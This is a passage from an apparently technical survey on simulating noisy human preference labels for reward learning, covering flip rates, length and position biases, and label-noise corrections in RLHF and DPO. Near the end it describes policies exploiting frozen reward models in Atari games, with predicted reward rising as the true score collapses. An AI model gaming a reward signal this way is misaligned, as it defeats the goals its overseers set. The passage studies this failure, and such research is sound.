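The variability figures suggest a lower flip rate. Suppose that all pairs are equally difficult and that an annotator gives its more usual label with probability p. A variability of 0.26 then corresponds to a p of about 0.80, and the crowdworkers' 0.35 to about 0.73. Flipping 25% of labels lowers p from 0.80 to 0.65, which gives a variability of 0.43, in line with the measured value. Matching the crowdworkers' 0.73 takes a flip rate of only about 12%. If the disagreements instead come from a group of pairs on which every choice is a coin toss, the required rate is about 15%. Both rates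 are below 17.5%, at which training on the simulated labels did not cause over-optimisation. A simulator with human-like variability would thus probably not have reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human feedback, so something besides random variation must have contributed to it.

Over-optimisation has several other possible causes. Gao and colleagues produced it with a gold model whose labels contained no random errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that it began earlier on relabelled AlpacaFarm data than on a larger data set, and attributes this to the smaller data set and a less accurate reward model. An experimenter can therefore get realistic-looking over-optimisation from too few labels or too small a reward model, even if the simulated errors are nothing like people's.

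The test also largely fails to detect directional bias, because each source of labels graded the models trained on its own labels or on a noisier version of them. If GPT-4 overvalues long answers, training on its labels makes the model write long answers, which GPT-4 then grades higher, so the win rate keeps rising.

### Whether rankings carry over to people

AlpacaFarm is mainly meant to show which training method works best before anyone pays for human labels. To test this, Dubois and colleagues compared a ranking based on simulated labels and grading with one based on human labels and grading. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical order. This figure includes four systems they had not trained themselves, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, for which only the grading differed. Without those four, the correlation was 0.94.

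Six models remain in that second comparison:

| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Trained on 10,000 example answers (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Trained on preferred answers only | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The fourth and fifth models learned from example answers and used no preference labels, so only four methods test the simulated feedback. The simulator ranked those four in the right order. A random ordering would be correct one time in 24, so this is encouraging but limited evidence. The simulated gap between PPO and best-of-n is also within the margin of error of about 1.8 points on each figure.

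The sizes of the effects carried over less well. Training on preferred answers alone made no difference in the simulation but lowered the score by more than six points with people. None of the six models beat Davinci003 in the simulation, but PPO clearly did with human labels and human graders. The best training settings changed too. PPO's penalty for drifting from its starting model had to be ten times as large with human labels (0.02) as with simulated ones (0.002), partly because the reward models' scores had a different scale. A researcher can use the simulator to choose between methods, but has to tune the chosen method again on human data.

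### Why the more faithful simulator trained a worse model

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to grade models trained on simulated labels. The starting model had a human win rate of 44%. After PPO training, the win rate was 43% with labels from the noisy pool, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% with human labels. They describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. The noisy pool is the better stand-in for studying how methods behave, but consistent labels are better for building a model that people will use.

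Label noise is part of the explanation. Flipping a quarter of 10,000 labels on close pairs leaves them roughly as informative as 2,500 unflipped labels. But noise cannot explain why human labels did best, since they varied much more than GPT-4's. The human labels had the advantage of coming from the same group of people who graded the results. Simulated labels also teach the model any preferences of the simulated annotators that people don't share.

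Simulated graders put the win rate at 46.8% after PPO training in the simulator, up from 36.7%, but human graders saw no improvement. A researcher who uses a language model for both labelling and grading should have people grade at least a sample of the outputs.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, show how to combine such a sample with cheap model judgments. People grade k randomly chosen pairs, the model grades all of them, and the corrected estimate is

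win rate = H − α(M_sample − M_all),

where H is the human win rate on the sample, and M_sample and M_all are the model's win rates on the sample and on all pairs. Suppose people prefer the new system in 52% of the sampled pairs, while the model prefers it in 60% of the sample but only 56% overall. The sample was apparently a little favourable to the new system, and with α = 0.5 the estimate drops to 50%. A model that always overrates the system by the same amount does no harm, because the error cancels in the brackets.

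The best α is the covariance of human and model judgments divided by the variance of the model judgments. With that value, the method reduces the number of human labels needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and model judgments. Zhou and colleagues saved at most 12.2% of human labels with an off-the-shelf model and 24.8% after training the model on earlier human judgments. These savings correspond to correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.5, and the method still needs most of the human labels.

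### Patterns in a model's disagreements

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to training. They trained image generators on 5,000 pairs of images, keeping the human labels on a quarter of them. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both images and text, labelled the rest. In a separate check, it agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs, while CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text, agreed on about half.

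Like the corrections that Frankel and colleagues compared with ABC-Align, the method gives the human labels full weight. It first computes the ordinary DPO loss with the model's labels on all pairs. Where a human label disagrees, it corrects the loss by cancelling the model's label and applying the human one. Since only one pair in four has a human label, each correction is weighted four times to account for similar mistakes on the pairs nobody checked.

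Pham and colleagues argue that random flips are a poor model of Qwen's errors. They examined the prompts on which Qwen and people disagreed, and found that Qwen put more weight on the style and content specified in the prompt. People favoured images that looked like photographs, and often overlooked missing details or a missing style such as "painting". The paper illustrates this with four prompts and reports no statistical test, so the pattern is plausible but its size is unknown. It is also debatable whether Qwen was wrong in these cases, because the experiment treats the human label as correct even when the person missed part of the prompt.

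To compare patterned errors with random ones, they replaced Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of which they had flipped at random. The scores below come from PickScore, an automatic scorer trained on human preferences. Two of the methods, label smoothing and DRO (which optimises for a worst case), are designed to handle unreliable labels.

| Labels on the other 75% of pairs | DPO | Label smoothing | DRO | DeDPO |
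|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Qwen | 21.71 | 21.64 | 21.63 | 21.91 |
| Human, with 20% flipped | 21.49 | 21.62 | 21.66 | 21.72 |

For comparison, DPO scored 21.76 with the 1,250 human labels alone and 21.88 with human labels on all 5,000 pairs. The methods for unreliable labels beat plain DPO when the errors were random, but did worse than it with Qwen's labels. So a method that helps with randomly flipped labels may not help with labels from a real model.

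Random flips also hurt DPO more than Qwen's errors did at about the same error rate, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that directional errors do more damage. A likely reason is that 5,000 labels are too few for random errors to average out. The flips also affected easy pairs, which Qwen probably labelled correctly. And because no person graded the images, the scores could miss some of the harm from Qwen's preferences. (DeDPO's score varied by only about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, but those runs do not show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.)

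Another experiment is more consistent with a directional bias. Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of pairs labelled by Qwen. DPO's score rose to 21.82 with about 8,000 such pairs, then fell to 21.69 with about 98,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Purely random errors should have become less harmful as the data grew, although the added pairs may also have had lower quality.

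In text classification, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders in 14 studies and finds that their disagreements are concentrated in texts that people also disagree about. The paper infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than from errors specific to the models. This doesn't rule out patterns like those in *DeDPO*, because errors on close pairs can still all favour the longer answer, as in the quality-and-length example.

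### Pools and imitated individuals

A pool of language models can disagree much less than a group of people. In *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, language-model annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, while people agreed on close to 80%. Such high agreement is a drawback in a simulator, because adding more such annotators brings little extra variety, though *TaP* presents it as a sign of reliability. In AlpacaFarm, most of the variation came from the underlying model and not the prompt, so an experimenter who wants a varied pool should start with different models. Its models, GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, also ranged widely in ability, and a pool of only strong recent models could be more uniform.

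Scripted pools of annotators avoid this problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, checks the test on simulated annotators who each tend towards particular labels when they err. In another condition, several annotators share a bias. The experimenter can set the amount of disagreement directly, but has to guess real annotators' habits.

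He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to learn those habits from data. They collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also choose "neutral". For each annotator and task, they drew prompt examples from 40 judgments and used the other 60 to test whether a language model could predict that person's choices. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference, and then which answer they would prefer.

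Some prompts added a log of the annotator's clicks and scrolling, and others the annotator's spoken explanation of each choice. The explanations improved predictions most, while the logs often made them worse. Each explanation took about five minutes, compared with just under a minute for the judgment itself.

The recommended version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight examples with explanations. It predicted 58% of harmlessness judgments and 56% of helpfulness judgments, compared with 48% and 50% for the same model without examples. Guessing among three labels would give 33%. These figures are favourable because He and colleagues chose this version from 64 combinations of model, data type and number of examples. Across all 64, accuracy averaged 48% for harmlessness and 51% for helpfulness.

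Some of the improvement was specific to the annotator, since accuracy fell by about three points for harmlessness and four for helpfulness when the examples came from someone else. However, averaged over all combinations, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than always predicting the annotator's most common label. On pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulation gave the right label 36% to 37% of the time. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority label would always be wrong on these pairs, but random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models in the study predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better. Nobody tested how consistently the annotators would repeat their own judgments, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

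People who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the majority were harder to imitate, especially on helpfulness. A pool of imitated individuals would therefore probably reproduce conventional annotators better than unusual ones and understate how much people differ. Annotators who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten who completed both. An experimenter could reproduce this trait without a language model by giving each scripted annotator its own equality threshold in the *B-Pref* program.

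## Setting error rates and biases from human data

Most pairs of answers have no known correct label, so researchers cannot count labeling errors directly, but they can count how often two annotators agree. To convert this agreement rate into a flip rate, they have to assume that each pair has one correct label, that every annotator reverses it with the same probability ε, and that annotators err independently.

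### From agreement to a flip rate

Under these assumptions, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If they agree on 66% of pairs, the square root is √0.32, or about 0.57, and ε is about 22%. Researchers discard the equation's second solution, 78%, because it would mean that people are usually wrong.

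Some papers compare one annotator with the majority vote of three others. If each annotator flips the label independently with probability ε, the majority errs with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, less often than a single annotator. A given agreement rate therefore implies a higher flip rate than it would between two single annotators. AlpacaFarm reports 66% agreement measured this way, which implies a flip rate of about 26%.

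| Agreement | Flip rate, two annotators | Flip rate, one annotator against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 31% |
| 66% | 22% | 26% |
| 70% | 18% | 23% |
| 75% | 15% | 19% |
| 80% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 5% | 8% |

Taking the flip rate from the wrong column changes how many labels a simulation needs. The number of labels required to convey the same information is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so a simulated annotator with a 26% flip rate needs about 36% more labels than one with a 22% flip rate.

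Agreement varies between data sets. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs. This implies a flip rate of about 17%. The agreement of nearly 80% in *TaP* implies a flip rate of about 11%.

Agreement also varies between subjects within a data set. The research-report paper reports it as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. When both labels are equally common, kappa equals 2 × agreement − 1, so it can go directly under the square root. Kappa ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts, which correspond to flip rates of about 15% and just over 20%. A simulator with one flip rate for all subjects would miss this difference.

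### Disagreements that are not errors

The conversion treats every disagreement as an error, but people may also disagree because two answers are so close that they choose between them at random, or because they want different things. Suppose 78% of a crowd always prefer the shorter answer, 22% always prefer the longer one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two randomly chosen members will still agree only 66% of the time.

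How well a reward model can do depends on why annotators disagree. The research-report paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. That bound is too low if annotators have the same underlying preferences and flip 17% of labels independently, because a perfect model would then match 83% of individual labels and 92% of three-person majorities. The bound is right if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts choose at random. Those would make up 57% of the pairs, and the experts would agree on all the others.

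Three labels per pair cannot distinguish these cases, because with only two possible labels the share of unanimous pairs follows from how often two annotators agree. With four labels per pair, independent flips at 17% would split the annotators evenly on 12% of pairs, while the mixture of toss-ups and clear pairs would do so on 21%. Collecting a fourth label on a few hundred pairs would be enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

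A high agreement rate does not show that directional bias is small, because a bias that all annotators share raises agreement. If two answers are equally good, unbiased annotators agree half the time by chance, but annotators who all favour the longer one agree every time. In the quality-and-length example, suppose every annotator has a length bias of b = 1 and a 10% flip rate. Two of them agree on 82% of pairs, and the formula correctly gives the 10% flip rate. But 30% of their labels are wrong, mostly because the annotators overvalue length.

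### Asking the same person twice

In a repeat test, each annotator labels some earlier pairs again. Someone with a stable but unusual preference gives the same label both times, while someone who makes a careless mistake or guesses at random often does not.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people label preferences. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, which corresponds to random errors on about 20% of labels. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" (15% errors) and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better" (29% errors).

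With so few comparisons, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%, and the difference between the two groups could be chance. People also had to prefer the same answer again to count as consistent, so somebody who switched to "about the same" presumably counts as inconsistent despite not reversing their preference. Still, the pattern is consistent with errors becoming rarer as the gap in quality grows. The 15% error rate that remains for strong preferences suggests combining the Bradley-Terry model with a constant flip rate, as the *B-Pref* program allows.

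An experimenter who has both kinds of agreement can separate unstable answers from lasting differences of opinion. Let s be the probability that a person's label departs from their own settled view, and d the probability that this view differs from the common one. If the two are independent,

2 × (agreement with oneself) − 1 = (1 − 2s)²,

2 × (agreement with others) − 1 = (1 − 2s)² · (1 − 2d)².

Suppose people agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 66% of the time. Then the rate of random slips, s, is about 11%, and the rate of lasting differences of opinion, d, is about 13%. Together they give an error rate of about 22%, and a single round of labels can't separate them. A simulator should draw slips anew for every label but keep each annotator's differences of opinion constant.

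*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference labels measure preferences, recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. In its example, 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 labels.

They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual reliability, which seems too few. If someone agrees with themselves on 16 of 20 repeats, their flip rate could be from about 1% to 25%. Pooling 500 repeats across annotators, with the same 80% agreement, narrows the range to 9–14%, and a simulator usually needs the pooled rate anyway.

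### Changing one thing at a time

To detect a stable bias, such as a preference for long answers, the experimenter has to change the length and leave everything else alone. Repeating the same comparison does not reveal the bias, because a person who has it will favour the long answer again.

The order of the answers is the easiest thing to change. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked eight people how similar pairs of answers were. Each person saw three pairs again at least 12 items later with the sides swapped, and also saw two pairs of identical answers. The same design would work for preferences if some repeats kept the original order for comparison, since a label that changes after a swap may be a slip or an order effect.

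In a preference task, showing people two identical answers measures position bias even more directly, because any consistent preference for one side must come from its position. To set the position bonus in a simulator, the experimenter can shuffle the order of the answers and count how often people choose the first one. In the quality-and-length example, if people choose the first answer 55% of the time, the bonus is about 0.13 standard deviations of the quality gap, before any correction for random flips.

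Rewording the question tests whether people respond to its meaning or to particular words. The two versions must mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair, but reject a pair in which one version covers accuracy and the other covers accuracy and completeness. A person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can still pass every consistency test while judging something other than what the researcher intended.

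Matched pairs apply the same idea to the answers. The similarity study edited some answers to add headings, bullet points or stock opening and closing lines, while trying to keep the content unchanged. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people judge advertising in chatbot answers, showed the same comparisons with and without an advertising label, so any systematic difference comes from the label.

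*LLMAdBench* also reports that two random halves of its data gave nearly the same average preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. These figures are little help in estimating individual error rates, because averages over 300 labels can reach a reliability of 0.97 even if two single labels agree only 55% of the time. The paper also warns against treating the figures as a ceiling on human performance.

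### Estimating a bias towards length

When matched pairs are not available, an experimenter can estimate a bias by regression on ordinary labels. For each pair, let q be the quality gap, ℓ the length gap, and s either +1 or −1 depending on whether answer A came first. A logistic regression then fits

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁q + w₂ℓ + w₃s).

The simulator's β is w₁, its length bias b is w₂/w₁, and its position bonus is w₃/w₁. For example, weights of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.12 give β = 1.2, b = 0.25 and a position bonus of 0.1.

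*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a regression of this form to 291 strong preferences, using twelve features such as the number of headings and how relevant the stored facts were. The regression predicts the choices of people outside its training data with 72.8% accuracy. But measuring a bias is harder than predicting choices, and the regression penalises large weights, which improves prediction but distorts the ratios that a simulator needs.

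Measuring q is harder. If longer answers tend to be better and the quality scores are noisy, the estimated length bias b will include some of the effect of quality and be too large. Matched pairs avoid this. Suppose an editor pads answers with 100 words that add nothing, and 56% of people prefer the padded version. The log-odds are ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, so with β = 1 the bias equals 0.24 points of quality per 100 words. If the padding makes an answer slightly worse, the true bias is larger.

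Most published figures for human labels are raw shares. The longer answer won 58% of comparisons in one data set discussed earlier, and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose it in 62%. In the quality-and-length example, an annotator with bias b and no random errors chooses the longer answer with probability ½ + arctan(b)/π, so shares of 58% and 62% correspond to b = 0.26 and b = 0.40.

Random flips pull the share towards one half, which hides part of the bias. With a 20% flip rate, b must be 0.73 to produce the 62% share. But if longer answers in these data were simply better, b could be zero. The raw shares are therefore compatible with anything from no bias to a strong one, and an experimenter who has only such figures should run the simulation across that whole range.

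A preference for answers that agree with the user's stated view is even harder to quantify. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert lists it among the known biases of human labels, along with formatting and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening, but he doesn't say how large any of them are. He also mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers.

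An experimenter could ask people who write opinionated prompts, and people who do not share their views, to label the same pairs of answers. The difference in how often the two groups choose the answer that agrees with the prompt would estimate how strongly people favour agreement with their own opinions. In the simulator, f would be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that does not.

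### Inconsistent scores in two data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

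Neither percentage is a good estimate of human error. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues created their prompts by rewriting each original at eleven levels of harm, so similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expected different ratings for four of the seven pairs. The definitions in their appendix fit the totals better than those in the main text, and under the appendix definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are people who rated the worse prompt as worse.

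On the three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These figures are more useful for a simulator, though one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

A bell curve is a poor model of rating errors. People rated two wordings of a question about how to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. The average ratings were almost identical, and 63% of people gave the two wordings ratings within 15 points of each other. A bell curve matched to that 63% would put 7% of the differences above 30 points, but the actual share was 22%. A simulator could reproduce this by adding small random errors to most ratings and occasional large ones to the rest.

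The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. An appendix reports that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold of 0.90. The paper does not explain the difference. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which people could reasonably score differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 also came from the same model.

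Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 exact repeats by hand:

| Interpretation | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference about the content | 25 |
| A preference formed on the spot, which changes with what the person notices | 14 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 |

In the most striking example, one person scored the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The table can't be used to tell how common such cases are, because it leaves out repeats with consistent scores. The categories also depend partly on the content. The coders assumed that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content are in the first row. The scores also come from conversations, so the same reply may have followed a different exchange each time.

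Annotators with less consistent ratings rated prompts as less harmful overall, with a correlation of −0.65, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. This claimed link between inconsistency and leniency has the largest consequences for a simulator because, if careless annotators are also lenient, their errors do not average out.

However, this result relies on a different measure of inconsistency, based on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as child harm, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes between them will have more varied ratings, and a lower average, than someone who rates them all as very harmful. The correlation may therefore reflect strictness as much as carelessness. Before giving lenient simulated annotators a higher error rate, an experimenter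 should check whether lenient people are also less consistent when they rate the exact same prompt more than once.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a lower figure. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% may be their sum. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming for 64% from the middle three of their eleven levels, so even small shifts can change a verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model.

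They also consider the objection that richer noise models could account for these patterns, for example by giving each annotator and each item its own parameters. They reply that an absent preference and an unstable one need different treatment, and that directional errors are hard to handle with a standard noise model.

For simulation, the objection seems largely right. A program can answer at random on greetings, vary the weight it gives to wording, and add a term for leniency. But one label per pair can't determine all these parameters, because several combinations would fit equally well. Repeats and rewording are valuable because they rule out some of these combinations.

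### What choices alone cannot reveal

The discarded solution of 78% is a simple case of a more general problem. An annotator who follows one reward and flips 22% of labels behaves exactly like one who follows the opposite reward and flips 78%. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the labels, so they choose the first description by assuming that people are right more often than wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.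 The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations do not help identify the reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. They show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

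- The person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions that they take, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid all those actions, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to include. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little to a program's length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a sensible account of a person from one in which their preferences are reversed and they always choose the option they like least.

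Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this informally. Their proofs also require a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. But the reversed-reward problem does not depend on the conjecture.

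With preference labels, the problem is most serious for biases. An annotator with true reward r and length bias b gives the same labels as an unbiased annotator who values length at b per unit. To call b · f a bias, the experimenter has to assume something that is not in the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They suggest that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

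Some measurements need only assumptions that few would dispute. Swapping the positions of two answers reveals position bias because nobody cares which side of the screen the better answer is on. A repeat test counts a changed label as an error because most people's preferences do not change in three days. Padding an answer measures length bias if everyone agrees that the extra words are worthless. A regression on length needs a stronger assumption, because the experimenter must decide how much of people's preference for longer answers is legitimate.

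Researchers can also estimate biases from cases where the goal is known. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that learns the planner from examples with a known reward. For preference labels, researchers could show people pairs of solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and measure how often they choose a wrong solution because it is longer. Applying that estimate to open-ended questions assumes that people weigh length similarly in both settings, which may not be true.

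If the assumption is still in doubt, the experimenter can grade the same trained system twice, once on r and once on r + b · f. This needs no extra training because the labels are the same under both interpretations. If a method does well only on r + b · f, its apparent success depends on treating people's taste for length as something they really want.

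## Running the experiment and reading its results

In an experiment with simulated annotators, researchers train the same learner several times, changing only the labels, and measure how much the label errors reduce the true reward it earns.

1. Set aside test pairs with correct labels before adding any errors.
2. Train the learner on oracle labels, and on the true reward itself if the method allows it. These runs show what the learner can reach when no label is wrong.
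3. Choose one kind of error and train at several strengths, for example with 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% wrong labels.
4. Do the same for every other kind of error, adjusting its setting until it gives the same shares of wrong labels.
5. Combine errors only after measuring them separately.
6. Repeat each condition with several random seeds.
7. Report the trained system's true reward, the reward model's accuracy on the clean test pairs, and the share of wrong labels that each condition actually had.

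### Matching, testing and repeating

The same value of a setting such as β produces different error rates on different tasks, so the experimenter has to match error rates by counting wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, took 1,000 training pairs and raised each setting in steps of 0.01 until the share of wrong labels reached its target. To get 20% wrong labels from the Bradley-Terry model, they had to divide the reward gap by 0.9 on a summarisation task and by 0.53 on a dialogue task. A share of 20% measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so counting over all the pairs is better, and in a simulation this takes almost no extra computation. In robotics, the pairs change as the policy improves, so the experimenter should keep counting throughout training.

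Even at the same error rate, a reward model learns different things from flips than from a directional bias. Matching the error rates only rules out the explanation that one annotator was wrong more often. The rates also need to match when bias and flips are combined. If a biased annotator gets a share w of labels wrong and the program then flips labels with probability ε, the total share is w + ε − 2wε, because some flips undo an error. A 10% bias and 10% flips give 18% wrong labels, so the fair comparison is an annotator with 18% flips and no bias.

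The test labels have to be correct because errors in them can make the wrong reward model look better, as with the length bias. The training and test sets also must not share runs or prompts, even if they have no pairs in common. Tien and colleagues paired every run with every other, and a random split of those pairs would put nearly every run in both sets.

The training loss gives a further check. If an otherwise perfect annotator flips each label with probability ε, the best possible predictor has an average loss of −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε), which is 0.33 at 10% flips and 0.50 at 20%. A training loss well below that level means the reward model has memorised wrong labels.

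Papers in this area usually average results over three to ten runs, which is often too few. Suppose the scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 150, roughly as RIME's do on a simulated walking robot. If the real difference between two conditions is 100, each condition needs 18 runs for that difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors by chance in about half of such experiments. Giving every method the same seeds and the same wrong labels helps, because some of the chance variation then cancels.

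### Finding the cause of a low true reward

When the true reward is low, the other measurements help to locate the fault:

| Accuracy on clean pairs | Reward predicted by the reward model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low, but rises with more labels | Any | Random errors that have not yet averaged out |
| Low, and stays there with more labels | Any | A directional bias, or a reward model that cannot represent the true reward |
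| High | High | The policy exploits flaws in the reward model that the test pairs do not cover |
| High | Low | Reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour |

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policies clearly exploited the reward models, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The exploitation did not persist when the annotator kept providing new labels, because the annotator could mark the exploiting behaviour as worse.

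A poor fit to the labels can also be harmless. In the racing game Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the policy played well. The game awards points continuously, so many labels rank two nearly identical clips. The reward model missed those small differences but learned to penalize crashes. Recording only the loss would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

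### Error sweeps

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their human annotators made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. They then simulated annotators with various error rates in nine games. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge. One possible reason is that this game rarely awards points, so most pairs of clips are ties and few labels carry information.

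In three games, people did worse than the oracle partly because, as well as making mistakes, they had different goals from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. No flip rate reproduces that behaviour, because it comes from a different goal. An experimenter who attributed the whole gap to noise would set the simulator's flip rate too high and leave out the bias.

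Gao, Alon and Metzler ran a similar sweep on language models. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired these answers at random. Their simulated annotators made one of three kinds of error: they flipped labels at a constant rate, drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model, or added normally distributed noise to each answer's score. The researchers trained with DPO at error rates from 5% to 50%, then counted how often the trained model's answer had a higher true reward than the original model's.

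When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Averaging predicts this pattern, since going from no flipped labels to 10% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.6, and going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Training still helped at 45% wrong labels and did harm at 50%, where the labels are random. A sweep that stops at 20% would therefore miss most of the damage, and the paper cites estimated error rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on one benchmark.

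At equal error rates, the three kinds of error did about the same harm, and the paper concludes that the rate of error matters but not the type. We think this holds only for errors like the three it tested, none of which favours any feature. The random amounts are meant to represent an imperfect reward model, but a real one tends to keep overrating the same features.

### Correcting the loss for flips

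One response to noisy labels is to change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did so for constant flips, and the result is the rDPO method that Afzali and colleagues later tested against a length bias. Let L be the DPO loss for a label as given and L′ the loss for the same label reversed. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss on the given label, L, minus 0.125 times the loss on the reversed label, L′. Averaged over the flips, the subtraction exactly cancels the effect of the wrong labels, so the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Label smoothing adds the two losses instead, as (1 − ε)L + εL′, and does not have this property.

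The correction does not restore the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as in the flip-rate arithmetic. The weights also grow quickly. At ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2, so every single wrong label pulls much harder.

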